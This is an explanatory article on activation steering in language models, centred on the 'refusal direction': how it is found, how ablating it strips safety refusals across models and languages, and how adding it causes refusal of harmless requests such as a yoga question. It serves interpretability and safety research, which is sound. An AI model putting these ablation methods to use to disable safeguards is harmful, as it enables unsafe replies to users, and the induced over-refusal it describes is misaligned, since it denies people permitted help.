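# Activation directions that work across contexts: the refusal direction and its limits

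## Directions, interventions and contexts

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through many layers, and uses the result to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. Activation steering methods change a model's behaviour by changing these intermediate numbers while the model runs, without retraining it. Usually, a researcher picks one direction in the space of possible values, then either shifts the numbers along that direction or removes their component along it. These interventions often work on some inputs and fail on others. The best-known exception is the refusal of harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found, in each of 13 chat models, a single direction that controls refusal.

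### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are Transformers. A Transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The other part, a small neural network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each token's vector separately. Each part computes a new vector and adds it to the old one.

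Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds to, but that does no processing itself. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a score for every possible next token.

An activation is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Because the stream is a sum, whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. This makes steering possible, since later layers process a vector that a researcher adds just as they process a contribution from an earlier layer.

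### Directions and what researchers do with them

A direction is a unit vector in activation space that researchers take to represent a concept or behaviour. The idea became prominent through word vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) cites a 2013 finding that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as though adding one fixed vector turned female words into male ones. Early results on such analogies were uneven, with GloVe word vectors solving 75% of them in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

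The most common way to find a direction is difference-in-means, which subtracts the mean activation on inputs without a property from the mean on inputs with it. The example below uses activations with two entries for simplicity, though real ones have far more. Suppose two polite messages give the activations (5, 6) and (7, 4), with mean (6, 5), and two blunt ones give (2, 2) and (4, 0), with mean (3, 1). The difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives the direction d = (0.6, 0.8).

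The dot product d·h measures how much of the direction d an activation h contains. It is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. For d = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

Additive steering aims to induce a behaviour by replacing h with h + a·d, where a sets the strength. With a = 5, the activation (2, 1) becomes (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5), and its component along d rises from 2 to 7. Every activation moves by the same amount, regardless of its starting value.

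Directional ablation is meant to suppress a behaviour by replacing h with h − (d·h)d, which removes the component along d. For (2, 1) that component is 2, so ablation subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The steered activation (5, 5) has a component of 7, and ablating it also gives (0.8, −0.6), because the two activations differed only along d. Ablation can set the component to an unusual value, though. In this example the blunt messages have an average component of 2.6 and the polite ones 7.6, so zero is atypical of both groups.

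A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations without changing them. A linear probe computes w·h for some direction w and uses the result as a score. The usual measure of a probe's quality is the AUROC, the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 means the ranking is inverted. With w = d, the polite messages score 7.8 and 7.4 and the blunt ones 2.8 and 2.4, so the AUROC is 1.

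Scores like this can drop sharply on new data. A post on the forum LessWrong, *cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, reports mean AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.91 for deception probes on held-out examples from their own dataset. When the probes were tested on other datasets, the mean was 0.468, and 11 of the 30 values were below 0.5.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. For vectors of length one, it equals their dot product, which is 0.96 for (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and 0 for the perpendicular pair (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Geometric similarity does not always predict whether two vectors affect behaviour similarly. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) compared the difference-in-means vector with the direction along which the activations varied most, for five traits in two models.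 The cosines ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet classifiers scored the outputs under either vector almost alike. Some of that agreement may reflect weak steering rather than similar effects, because the study compared steered outputs with each other, and two vectors that both do very little would also agree.

### Why the same push can have different effects

Additive steering adds the same vector to every activation, but later layers are nonlinear and may not respond to it in the same way each time. Many units in an MLP output zero or close to it until their input passes a threshold. For example, a later layer might add the two entries of the activation to get a sum s, which two such units then act on. The first unit promotes a behaviour once s exceeds 8, and the second inhibits it twice as strongly once s exceeds 12. The score for the behaviour is then max(0, s − 8) − 2·max(0, s − 12).

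The push (3, 4) always raises s by 7. On the activation (2, 1), s goes from 3 to 10 and the score rises from 0 to 2. On (−3, −1), s goes from −4 to 3 and the score stays at 0. On (6, 4), s goes from 10 to 17 and the score falls from 2 to −1. The same vector at the same strength induced the behaviour in the first case, did not change it in the second and suppressed it in the third.

In Venkatesh and Kurapath's general form, a small push of size a along a direction d changes the model's output scores by roughly a·J(x)d. The Jacobian, J(x), is a table of how strongly each output score responds to each entry of the activation, and it differs from one input x to the next. The approximation weakens for larger pushes because terms that grow with the square of a begin to matter.

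Attention heads, the units of a layer's attention part, copy information from one token's residual stream into another's, and which tokens they copy from depends on the vectors at both ends. One token's activation is therefore only part of the computation's state. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) divides the difference between a model's responses to two versions of an input into two terms: the effect of changing the last token's activation while the surrounding computation stays fixed, and the effect of changing the surrounding computation while that activation stays fixed. The second term need not be zero, which is why transplanting one token's entire activation from another run may fail to bring back that run's answer.

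Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest a further reason, based on the geometry of the space, in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so a model that represents more than n concepts must let some of them overlap. For example, three independent concepts cannot all be perpendicular in the two-number space above. Pushing toward one concept then shifts others too, and whether those shifts help or hinder depends on the mixture of concepts in the input. A steering vector is an average over many inputs, so it does not contain information about the mixture in any one of them.

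Gao and colleagues tested 100 concepts and found the pattern they had predicted. Their derivation assumes an idealized space in which each point corresponds to one output. It does not predict whether steering will succeed in an individual case, because they argue that this depends on a part of the geometry that difference vectors cannot reveal.

In real models, the same intervention can have opposite effects in different contexts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes an intervention that, in an empty context, biased a model toward answering as if every question in a set were factual. After a long conversation about chakras, it had the opposite effect. The effects were more consistent for a second set of questions, about consciousness. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues,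 2024) had already reported that, for many behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. Context dependence is therefore to be expected, and a direction that works in nearly every context needs an explanation.

### What counts as a context

Context here means whatever varies while the behaviour stays the same. It includes the topic, wording and language of a request, its format (for instance, multiple-choice or open-ended), and the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. It also includes the reason for the behaviour, which is easier to overlook. A model may decline a request because the request is dangerous or because the model lacks the information to answer, and both replies can begin with the same apology.

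Transfer is the effect that a direction extracted in one context has in another. Tan and colleagues, for example, took vectors from plain prompts and applied them to prompts in which the user's message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour being steered. They measured transfer by dividing the effect of the transferred vector by the effect of a vector extracted in the target context. A ratio of 1 means that the two vectors work equally well. The ratio is not very informative when the target context's own vector has a weak effect, so it should be reported with the raw effects.

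A system prompt can also change the direction researchers find. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) re-extracted the vectors for traits such as assertiveness while prompts had the model play different characters. The vectors varied with the character, as did steering effects and probe accuracy.

A direction from one model has no meaning in another, whose activations may have a different number of entries. When Arditi and colleagues report a result for 13 models, they mean that the same method found a separate working direction in each.

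The definition of the property also matters. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a direction is testable only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the property and the data. One of their examples is a small Transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes on its activations distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%.

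### Three meanings of "generalizes"

When researchers say that a direction generalizes, they can mean that it detects the property in new contexts, that adding it induces the behaviour there, or that ablating it suppresses the behaviour there. They often show one of these and assume the others.

Detection shows that the information is present in the activations but, as Lee and colleagues stress, not that the model uses it to produce its output. The best direction for detection can also differ from the best one for steering, and Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain why in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. In the earlier example, the groups' averages differ by (3, 4). If the two entries vary independently within each group, with variances 1 and 16, the second is too noisy to help much in telling the groups apart. The standard classifier for this case divides each entry of the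 difference by its variance, which gives the direction (3, 0.25), almost the first axis alone. Steering along that direction would hardly change the second entry, where the groups' averages differ most.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a continuous range of directions between these two extremes in three chat models. For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that steered best were closer to the difference-in-means than those that detected best. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

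A direction can also induce a behaviour when added without suppressing it when ablated. Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and ablating it tests whether it is necessary. Another LessWrong post, *a necessity check for linear safety probes*, ran both tests for refusal and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In Llama-3, a trained probe's direction detected and steered sycophancy, but ablating it did not measurably reduce sycophancy. Ablating the difference-in-means direction from the same model did. The study is small, was done by one independent researcher and has not been peer reviewed. A failed ablation also doesn't prove that a direction is unnecessary, because later layers can rebuild what the ablation removed.

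Both interventions must also be selective, changing the target behaviour and as little else as possible. A large enough push can stop a model from flattering its users simply by garbling all its output. Arditi and colleagues therefore chose among candidate directions partly by how little each changed other behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions only at equal side effects, which they measured as the shift in the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated sentences. They caution that equal disturbance on neutral text may not mean equal disturbance on the task itself, so an intervention that looks selective in one context still needs to be checked in others.

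A direction can pass one of these tests and fail another in the same context. It can also pass a test in English chat but fail it in another language or under a different system prompt. For refusal, truth and misalignment, the question is which directions pass which tests, and why.

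## One direction across many prompts and models

A study by Arditi and colleagues, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, made refusal the standard example of a behaviour that one direction controls. The study covers 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. All are open models, so anyone can download them and read or change their activations.

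### Finding the direction

For each model, Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions from published collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They recorded the model's activations at the last tokens of the prompt, which come after the user's request and just before the reply. The difference between the two sets' mean activations gave a candidate direction.

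They repeated this at every layer and each closing token, so a model with 40 layers and five closing tokens, for example, has 200 candidates. They tried each candidate on a separate validation set of prompts. They kept the one that reduced refusal most when ablated, provided that adding it also induced refusal and that ablating it hardly changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts. They then ran the main tests on 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca.

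The separate validation set matters because, among 200 candidates, some will do well on any given set of prompts partly by luck. If the researchers had chosen the winner on the test prompts, its score would have included that luck. Because they selected one direction from many, Arditi and colleagues showed only that each model has at least one direction of this kind that controls refusal. This is a weaker claim than that the difference between harmful and harmless prompts controls refusal wherever one measures it. The evidence is that the winner suppresses and induces refusal on new prompts, since it had to do both on the validation prompts to be selected.

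### Removing and adding the direction

Arditi and colleagues scored the replies in two ways. A keyword check counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Llama Guard 2, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, then labelled the reply as harmful or not. This second score shows whether the model complied. The keyword check alone would be misleading, because a reply that changes the subject or makes no sense doesn't count as a refusal if it contains no stock phrase.

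Ablating the direction throughout each model sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests in all 13 models and made unsafe replies common. Adding the direction on harmless requests made the models refuse those too. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be harmful.

In these tests, the direction is necessary for refusal, because the models mostly stop refusing without it, and sufficient, because adding it makes them refuse even harmless requests. Both findings apply only to the kinds of prompts tested, which were English requests in an ordinary chat format, and the harmful ones were openly harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, in different domains and styles.

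Neither test shows what the direction represents. Ablation and addition would have the same effects whether the direction carried the model's decision to refuse or its assessment that a request is dangerous, which later layers then turned into a refusal. The yoga reply fits the second possibility. Arditi and colleagues say that they use the name "refusal direction" for convenience and that the direction may stand for something like harm or danger.

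### Effects on other abilities

To check that ablation was selective, the researchers compared each model with and without the direction on four benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), ARC (school science), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). On MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, the scores of every ablated model except Qwen 7B and Yi 34B were within the 99% confidence intervals of the original scores.

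TruthfulQA was the exception, with accuracy falling consistently after ablation. Arditi and colleagues note that some of its questions concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. Rejecting a false premise in such a question is truthful but also resembles a refusal. The drop may therefore come from this overlap rather than from general damage, but it shows that ablation changes more than the refusal of harmful requests.

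### The system prompt changes the result

In one of the paper's tests, context mattered a great deal. Arditi and colleagues counted how often a model with the direction removed gave harmful answers to 159 requests from HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests. They ran the test once with the model's default system prompt and once without it.

Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% of the requests (36) with its default system prompt and 79.9% (127) without one. Qwen 7B barely changed, complying with 79.2% (126) with its system prompt and 74.8% (119) without one. The same method thus appears to work about equally well on both models without a system prompt, and far less well on Llama-2 with one.

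Arditi and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to the content of the prompts. Llama-2's default system prompt contains an explicit instruction to avoid harmful, unethical or toxic content, while Qwen's is a generic line about being a helpful assistant. If they are right, ablation removes the model's own tendency to refuse but not its ability to follow instructions, and one of Llama-2's instructions is effectively to refuse. The comparison can't confirm this explanation, because the two models also differ in many other ways, including how closely they follow a system prompt.

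Later evidence suggests that a safety instruction does not always have this effect. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) paired harmful requests with an instruction to refuse all such requests. In both models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, ablating one direction suppressed refusal with or without the instruction. Llama-2's resistance may therefore depend on its prompt or training, but that resistance still shows that a success rate measured under one system prompt may not hold under another.

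### Refusal before chat training

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, then turn it into a chat model through post-training. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example conversations, and continues with methods that reward preferred answers. Arditi and colleagues assumed that refusal comes from fine-tuning alone.

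In *Base LLMs refuse too*, a short study on the Alignment Forum, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that base models also refuse harmful requests. They gave 100 such requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B). On average, the base models refused 48% of them, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were already distinguishing between the two kinds of request.

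Kissane and colleagues then tested whether a refusal direction from a chat model works in its base model. It did in Qwen and Gemma. Adding the direction raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests to more than 88% and also made them refuse harmless ones, while ablating it almost eliminated their refusals. The researchers concluded that, in these two models, chat training strengthens a mechanism that already exists.

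LLaMA 1 7B behaved differently. The base model refused about half of the harmful requests, often bluntly. Adding a refusal direction made it refuse more, but ablation did not stop it from refusing. In its chat version, Vicuna 7B, ablation worked with Vicuna's own direction but not with the base model's. Adding the base model's direction often produced what the study calls incompetent refusals, in which the model claims that it doesn't understand the request or can't help.

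One possible explanation is that the newer base models had already seen chat-style refusals in training. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their training text may contain its replies. Commenters on the post added that Qwen's developers trained their next generation of base models on synthetic text and instruction data, and that Google filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's data. LLaMA 1's training data predates ChatGPT, so copied ChatGPT replies cannot explain its refusals. A follow-up test in the comments found that Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public dataset, refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain user-and-assistant format. With a system prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though often by claiming incompetence. Models evidently learn from ordinary text that assistants sometimes refuse, but how often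 they refuse depends heavily on the prompt.

### From base model to chat model

Kissane and colleagues mostly transferred directions from the chat model to the base model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, also tested transfer from the base model to post-trained models. They extracted a refusal direction from each of three related models: the base model Llama-3.1-8B, a version with only supervised fine-tuning (Tülu 3 SFT), and Meta's fully trained Instruct version. They used these directions to suppress refusal on 100 harmful requests and to induce it on 100 harmless ones. The refusal rates below come from a keyword check on the opening of each reply.

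| Model tested | Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused: before → after ablation | Harmless requests refused: before → after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 21% → 17% | 1% → 59% |
| SFT | SFT | 99% → 79% | 1% → 100% |
| SFT | Base | 99% → 99% | 1% → 85% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 98% → 1% | 0% → 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 98% → 36% | 0% → 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 98% → 95% | 0% → 8% |

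Removing the Instruct model's own refusal direction nearly eliminates refusal, and adding it makes the model refuse everything, which matches the 2024 result almost exactly. The base model's direction has very little effect in the Instruct model. It has a larger effect in the SFT model, where adding it makes the model refuse 85% of harmless requests, but removing it doesn't change how often the model refuses harmful ones.

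The failure occurred even though post-training had not scrambled all of the model's directions. In the same family of models, Du and colleagues found that a direction for whether a statement is true worked about as well in the chat models when taken from the base model as when taken from the chat models themselves. They also report limited transfer of the refusal direction from base to chat models for Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the two families in which Kissane and colleagues had found good transfer from chat to base.

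In the single-author preprint *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured how far apart the two directions are in OLMo-3-7B. The research institute Ai2, which developed the model, publishes intermediate versions from throughout training, so researchers can follow a direction as it forms. The refusal direction in the finished chat model had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the corresponding direction in the base model. Two random directions in the same space would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.012. A stricter comparison, using random directions that follow the spread of the model's own activations, gave values below 0.070 in 95% of cases. The base and chat models' directions are therefore related, but only weakly.

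Reblitz-Richardson estimated each direction from separate halves of the prompts, and the two estimates agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.99, so noise does not explain the low value. Over 13 versions from the last stage of pre-training, the base direction settled into a stable form but did not gradually turn toward the eventual chat direction. The cosine between them stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

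These results are compatible with the direction transferring from chat to base models. A base model can already contain the later processing that turns certain activations into a refusal, so adding the chat model's direction triggers it. Post-training may then create a new and more reliable signal that feeds into this processing. The base model's own difference-in-means would miss that signal because the base model doesn't have it yet. None of the three studies tests this explanation directly, but they show that the ability to refuse predates chat training and that the direction controlling refusal in a chat model is largely a product of that training.

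### Newer models

The original 13 models and those studied by Kissane and colleagues all date from 2024 or earlier. Researchers have since repeated the result on several newer models, all much smaller than the largest of the original 13.

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct check, comparing a single direction with sets of two, three and five in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. A language model judged whether each reply was a refusal and whether it was coherent. One direction was enough to induce refusal on harmless requests and suppress it on harmful ones, although several distinct directions could do this. Adding more directions helped little, and in Qwen2.5-3B, ablating three or five began to make the replies incoherent. Wang and colleagues did not get the same control over refusals unrelated to safety.

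*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) checked its refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B by removing it, which lowered refusal, and adding it, which raised refusal. The study also used WMDP, a benchmark of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When the model had to answer by choosing a letter, removing the direction left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged. When it could answer freely, removing the direction made refusal less likely on questions it usually refused. This is good evidence that the direction selectively affects whether the model will answer, not whether it can pick the right answer.

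Reblitz-Richardson found that ablation reduced OLMo-3-7B's refusal rate from 25% to 0%, while the model's score on a test of moral judgement hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). The low starting rate makes this a less demanding test of ablation than the one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which refused almost every harmful request before the intervention.

In these replications, the effect of ablation was most clearly weaker in the Tülu 3 SFT model, which still refused 79% of harmful requests after its own direction was ablated. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, saw a similar difference between training stages in the much smaller OLMo-2 1B, where the direction began to work after supervised fine-tuning but was less effective at that stage than in the final model. A model can therefore refuse very reliably while depending less on any one direction than other models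 do.

Labunets also suggests that a single direction works so well because refusals tend to begin the same way. During fine-tuning, the model learns to give a high probability to the first token of each example reply. For an activation h at the last layer, the training signal for a first token r pushes h along w − m, where w is the vector the model uses to score r and m is the average of all tokens' scoring vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities for those tokens. If nearly every example refusal opens with the same words, such as "I'm sorry", then w is the same each time. Training therefore pushes the activations for a request about weapons and a request about fraud in much the same direction, even though the topics have little in common.

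Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is close to 1 when a set of vectors lies mostly along one line and larger when the vectors spread out. For the first tokens of the example refusals, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token, so it is 1 if all the refusals start with the same token and 4 if they are split evenly among four tokens. Labunets predicted that more varied openings would spread out the resulting changes in activations, so that removing a single direction would have less effect.

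As predicted, in controlled fine-tuning of OLMo-2 1B, more varied openings went together with higher stable ranks and weaker effects from ablation. This is a case study of one small model with synthetic training data, and the training signals only partially match the final refusal direction. The finding would still explain why the direction transfers so easily from one harmful topic to another, and suggests that the result depends partly on a pattern in the training data that developers could change.

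*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent models with their predecessors and found that, after directions were removed, more refusal remained in the newer Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models, but not in the newer Mistral Small. The pooled difference was close to zero after statistical adjustment.

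## Transfer across languages

Every test described so far used English prompts. Translation is a demanding change of context because it replaces nearly every token of a request while keeping its meaning. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether refusal directions still work after translation. This is not the Wang team that compared one refusal direction with sets of several.

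### Fourteen languages

The researchers used Google Translate to turn collections of English requests into 13 other languages, including German, Chinese, Thai and Yoruba. The resulting dataset, PolyRefuse, has 572 harmful test requests in each language. To find a direction in a given language, they followed Arditi and colleagues' method with 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, but first discarded harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse. They translated the replies back into English and used the WildGuard classifier to label each one as a refusal or as compliance. Any reply that was not a refusal counted as compliance, and a small share of the compliant replies contained nothing harmful.

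Even without any intervention, the models complied with harmful requests far more often in some languages than in others.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Wang and colleagues call a language safety-aligned if a model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. Yoruba clearly does not meet this definition, but they apply it loosely, counting Thai as safety-aligned although Qwen complied with a fifth of the harmful requests in Thai.

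Ablating the English direction substantially increased compliance in all the languages and models tested. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma, ablating a direction taken from German, Chinese or Thai brought compliance close to or above 90% in the other safety-aligned languages. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred widely.

A direction extracted from Yoruba transferred poorly to other languages in Llama and Qwen, and somewhat better in Gemma, which refuses more Yoruba requests than the other two models. But ablating the English direction raised Gemma's compliance with Yoruba requests from 57% to 87%, so Gemma's refusals in Yoruba depend largely on the direction found in English.

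This effect depends on which difference between harmful and harmless activations is removed. In Llama, ablating the selected English direction cut refusal of English requests from 99% to 2% and lowered the MMLU score only from 68.5 to 68.0. Ablating difference-in-means vectors from two other places in the model left refusal at 100% and 55% and lowered the MMLU score more.

Adding a refusal direction from English, German or Thai reduced compliance with harmful requests to nearly zero in most languages. Compliance fell less in Yoruba, where adding the English direction to Gemma reduced it from 58% to 28%.

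### Parallel directions and poor separation

Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to the geometry of the activations. For each pair of languages, they measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction of one and the difference-in-means vectors of the other. The similarity was consistently high around the layer from which they extracted the refusal direction. If harmful requests differ from harmless ones along nearly the same direction in German and in Thai, removing the direction found in either language also removes it in the other.

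The models refuse less often in some languages, which parallel directions alone would not explain. Wang and colleagues attribute this to poor separation outside English, where the activations for harmful and harmless requests lie closer together relative to their spread. They measured separation with the silhouette score. For each activation, let a be its average distance to the others in its own group and b its average distance to those in the other group. The activation's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, so an activation with a = 2 and b = 3 scores (3 − 2)/3 ≈ 0.33. The average over all activations is near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap.

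In Llama, the silhouette score was 0.50 for English, between 0.22 and 0.24 for German, Thai and Chinese, and 0.32 for Yoruba. By this measure, Llama separates harmful from harmless requests better in Yoruba than in German, although it complied with 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Yoruba also scored higher than German in Qwen, and had the lowest score of the five languages only in Gemma. Wang and colleagues respond that the Yoruba groups are compact, which raises the score even if the distance between them is small. That may be right, but then the score alone cannot explain why refusal fails in some languages and not in others.

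Their comparison of refused and answered requests within the same language is more convincing. The activations for harmful requests that a model answered fell between those for harmless requests and those for harmful requests it refused. In six languages, the researchers shifted the activations of the answered requests by the average difference between the two harmful groups. Compliance with these requests fell from 100% to between 0% and 25%, depending on the model and language. The models could still refuse in those languages, but before the shift, the activations had not moved far enough toward refusal.

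### Directions from low-resource languages

Yoruba is the only language in PolyRefuse that is clearly low-resource, meaning it has little digital text and few language tools. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added three more: Belarusian; Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia; and Tajik, a close relative of Persian written in Cyrillic. Ivanova repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B, extracting a direction from English and from each new language, then ablating each direction and testing the model on requests in all four languages. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model complied with.

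| Direction ablated | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

At first sight the Bashkir direction seems to work on Bashkir, since the model complied with 72.2% of requests after its removal. But the model had complied with 87.9% before. Ivanova therefore divides the change in compliance by the largest increase that was possible:

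normalized effect = (after − before) / (1 − before)

The result is 1 if ablation ends every remaining refusal, 0 if it changes nothing, and negative if the model refuses more than before. For the English direction on Belarusian requests, it is (0.998 − 0.247)/(1 − 0.247) = 0.751/0.753, almost exactly 1. For the Bashkir direction on Bashkir requests, it is (0.722 − 0.879)/(1 − 0.879) = −0.157/0.121 = −1.30. Ablating the Bashkir direction increased refusals from about 69 to about 159 of the 572 Bashkir requests.

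The normalized effect can also help identify a successful transfer that looks negligible in percentage points. The English direction raised compliance in Tajik by only seven points, but only eight were possible, so the normalized effect is 0.89. Refusals fell from about 46 to 5. In Bashkir, the normalized effect was 0.81, and refusals fell from about 69 to 13. Because there were so few refusals to begin with, a handful of replies can noticeably change the normalized effect, so it is best read together with the counts.

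Transfer depends heavily on the source language. The English direction works in Bashkir, but the Bashkir direction has almost no effect in English. The Belarusian direction transfers better than the Bashkir one but less well than the English one. It is nearly as effective as the English direction on English and Belarusian requests, but its normalized effect is 0.56 in Tajik and only 0.13 in Bashkir.

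Ivanova concludes that the directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably change refusal in any language, including their own. The figures support this for Bashkir but are more mixed for Tajik. The Tajik direction had no effect on Tajik requests, but it raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9% (a normalized effect of 0.63) and had a weaker effect in English.

A direction extracted from a language in which the model rarely refuses probably fails because difference-in-means captures any average difference between harmful and harmless requests, not only refusal. If the model answers both kinds, that difference may contain little refusal signal and will mostly reflect other things, such as topic. Keeping only the harmful requests that the model was inclined to refuse should help, but if it refuses only one in ten, few are left to average.

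The geometry is consistent with this. Only the Belarusian direction was close to parallel with the English one. At the layer where Ivanova extracted the English direction, the Bashkir direction had a cosine similarity of about −0.01 with it. The Bashkir and English directions were more similar at later layers, and the Tajik and English directions were most similar at earlier ones, so other layers may contain a usable signal. The silhouette scores were 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. In these results, unlike in Wang and colleagues' data, the model refuses more in languages with better separation, apart from a small reversal between Tajik and Bashkir.

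These results come from one model and machine-translated requests. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of the three new languages, checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and is least confident about Bashkir. Poor translations could produce part of this pattern, because the model may not detect the harm in a garbled request, and harmful and harmless requests would then look more alike.

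Directions for features other than refusal can also show some transfer between languages. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) describes taking directions for figures of speech from one language and adding them while a model wrote in another. Over 408 comparisons, the average success rate rose from 12.1% to 20.4%, with gains that varied by source and target language. This effect is much weaker than the near-complete one that Wang and colleagues found for refusal.

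### Missing, or present but not triggered

When a model answers harmful requests in some language, its later layers may not turn activations along the refusal direction into a refusal in that language. Alternatively, the direction may still work, but requests in that language may produce too small a component along it to trigger a refusal.

Suppose a model refuses whenever the component along a direction d exceeds 5. Harmful requests have an average component of 8 in English and 2 in Bashkir. The model then refuses most harmful requests in English, but only the few with unusually high components in Bashkir. Ablating d ends those few refusals, and adding 4 to each request's component along d raises the Bashkir average to 6, which makes the model refuse many more. A direction extracted from Bashkir would contain little of d, because harmful and harmless requests in Bashkir hardly differ along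 it. If d were missing in Bashkir, neither ablating nor adding it would affect refusal.

Ivanova's results mostly fit the second possibility. Ablating the English direction ended most of the remaining refusals in Bashkir and Tajik. Adding it lowered compliance with harmful requests from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, from 92% to 43% in Tajik, and to 1% in Belarusian.

The model still answered some requests in Bashkir and Tajik after the refusal direction was added. Either too little of the direction was added for these languages, or the later layers turn it into a refusal less reliably in them. Failure to recognize the harm doesn't explain these answers by itself, because adding the direction in English makes models refuse even harmless requests.

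Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found evidence for both. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones. The researchers computed one difference-in-means direction from all ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the others. It separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all of them. But harmful requests scored lower in the low-resource languages, and the models had to be steered further along the direction there before refusal peaked.

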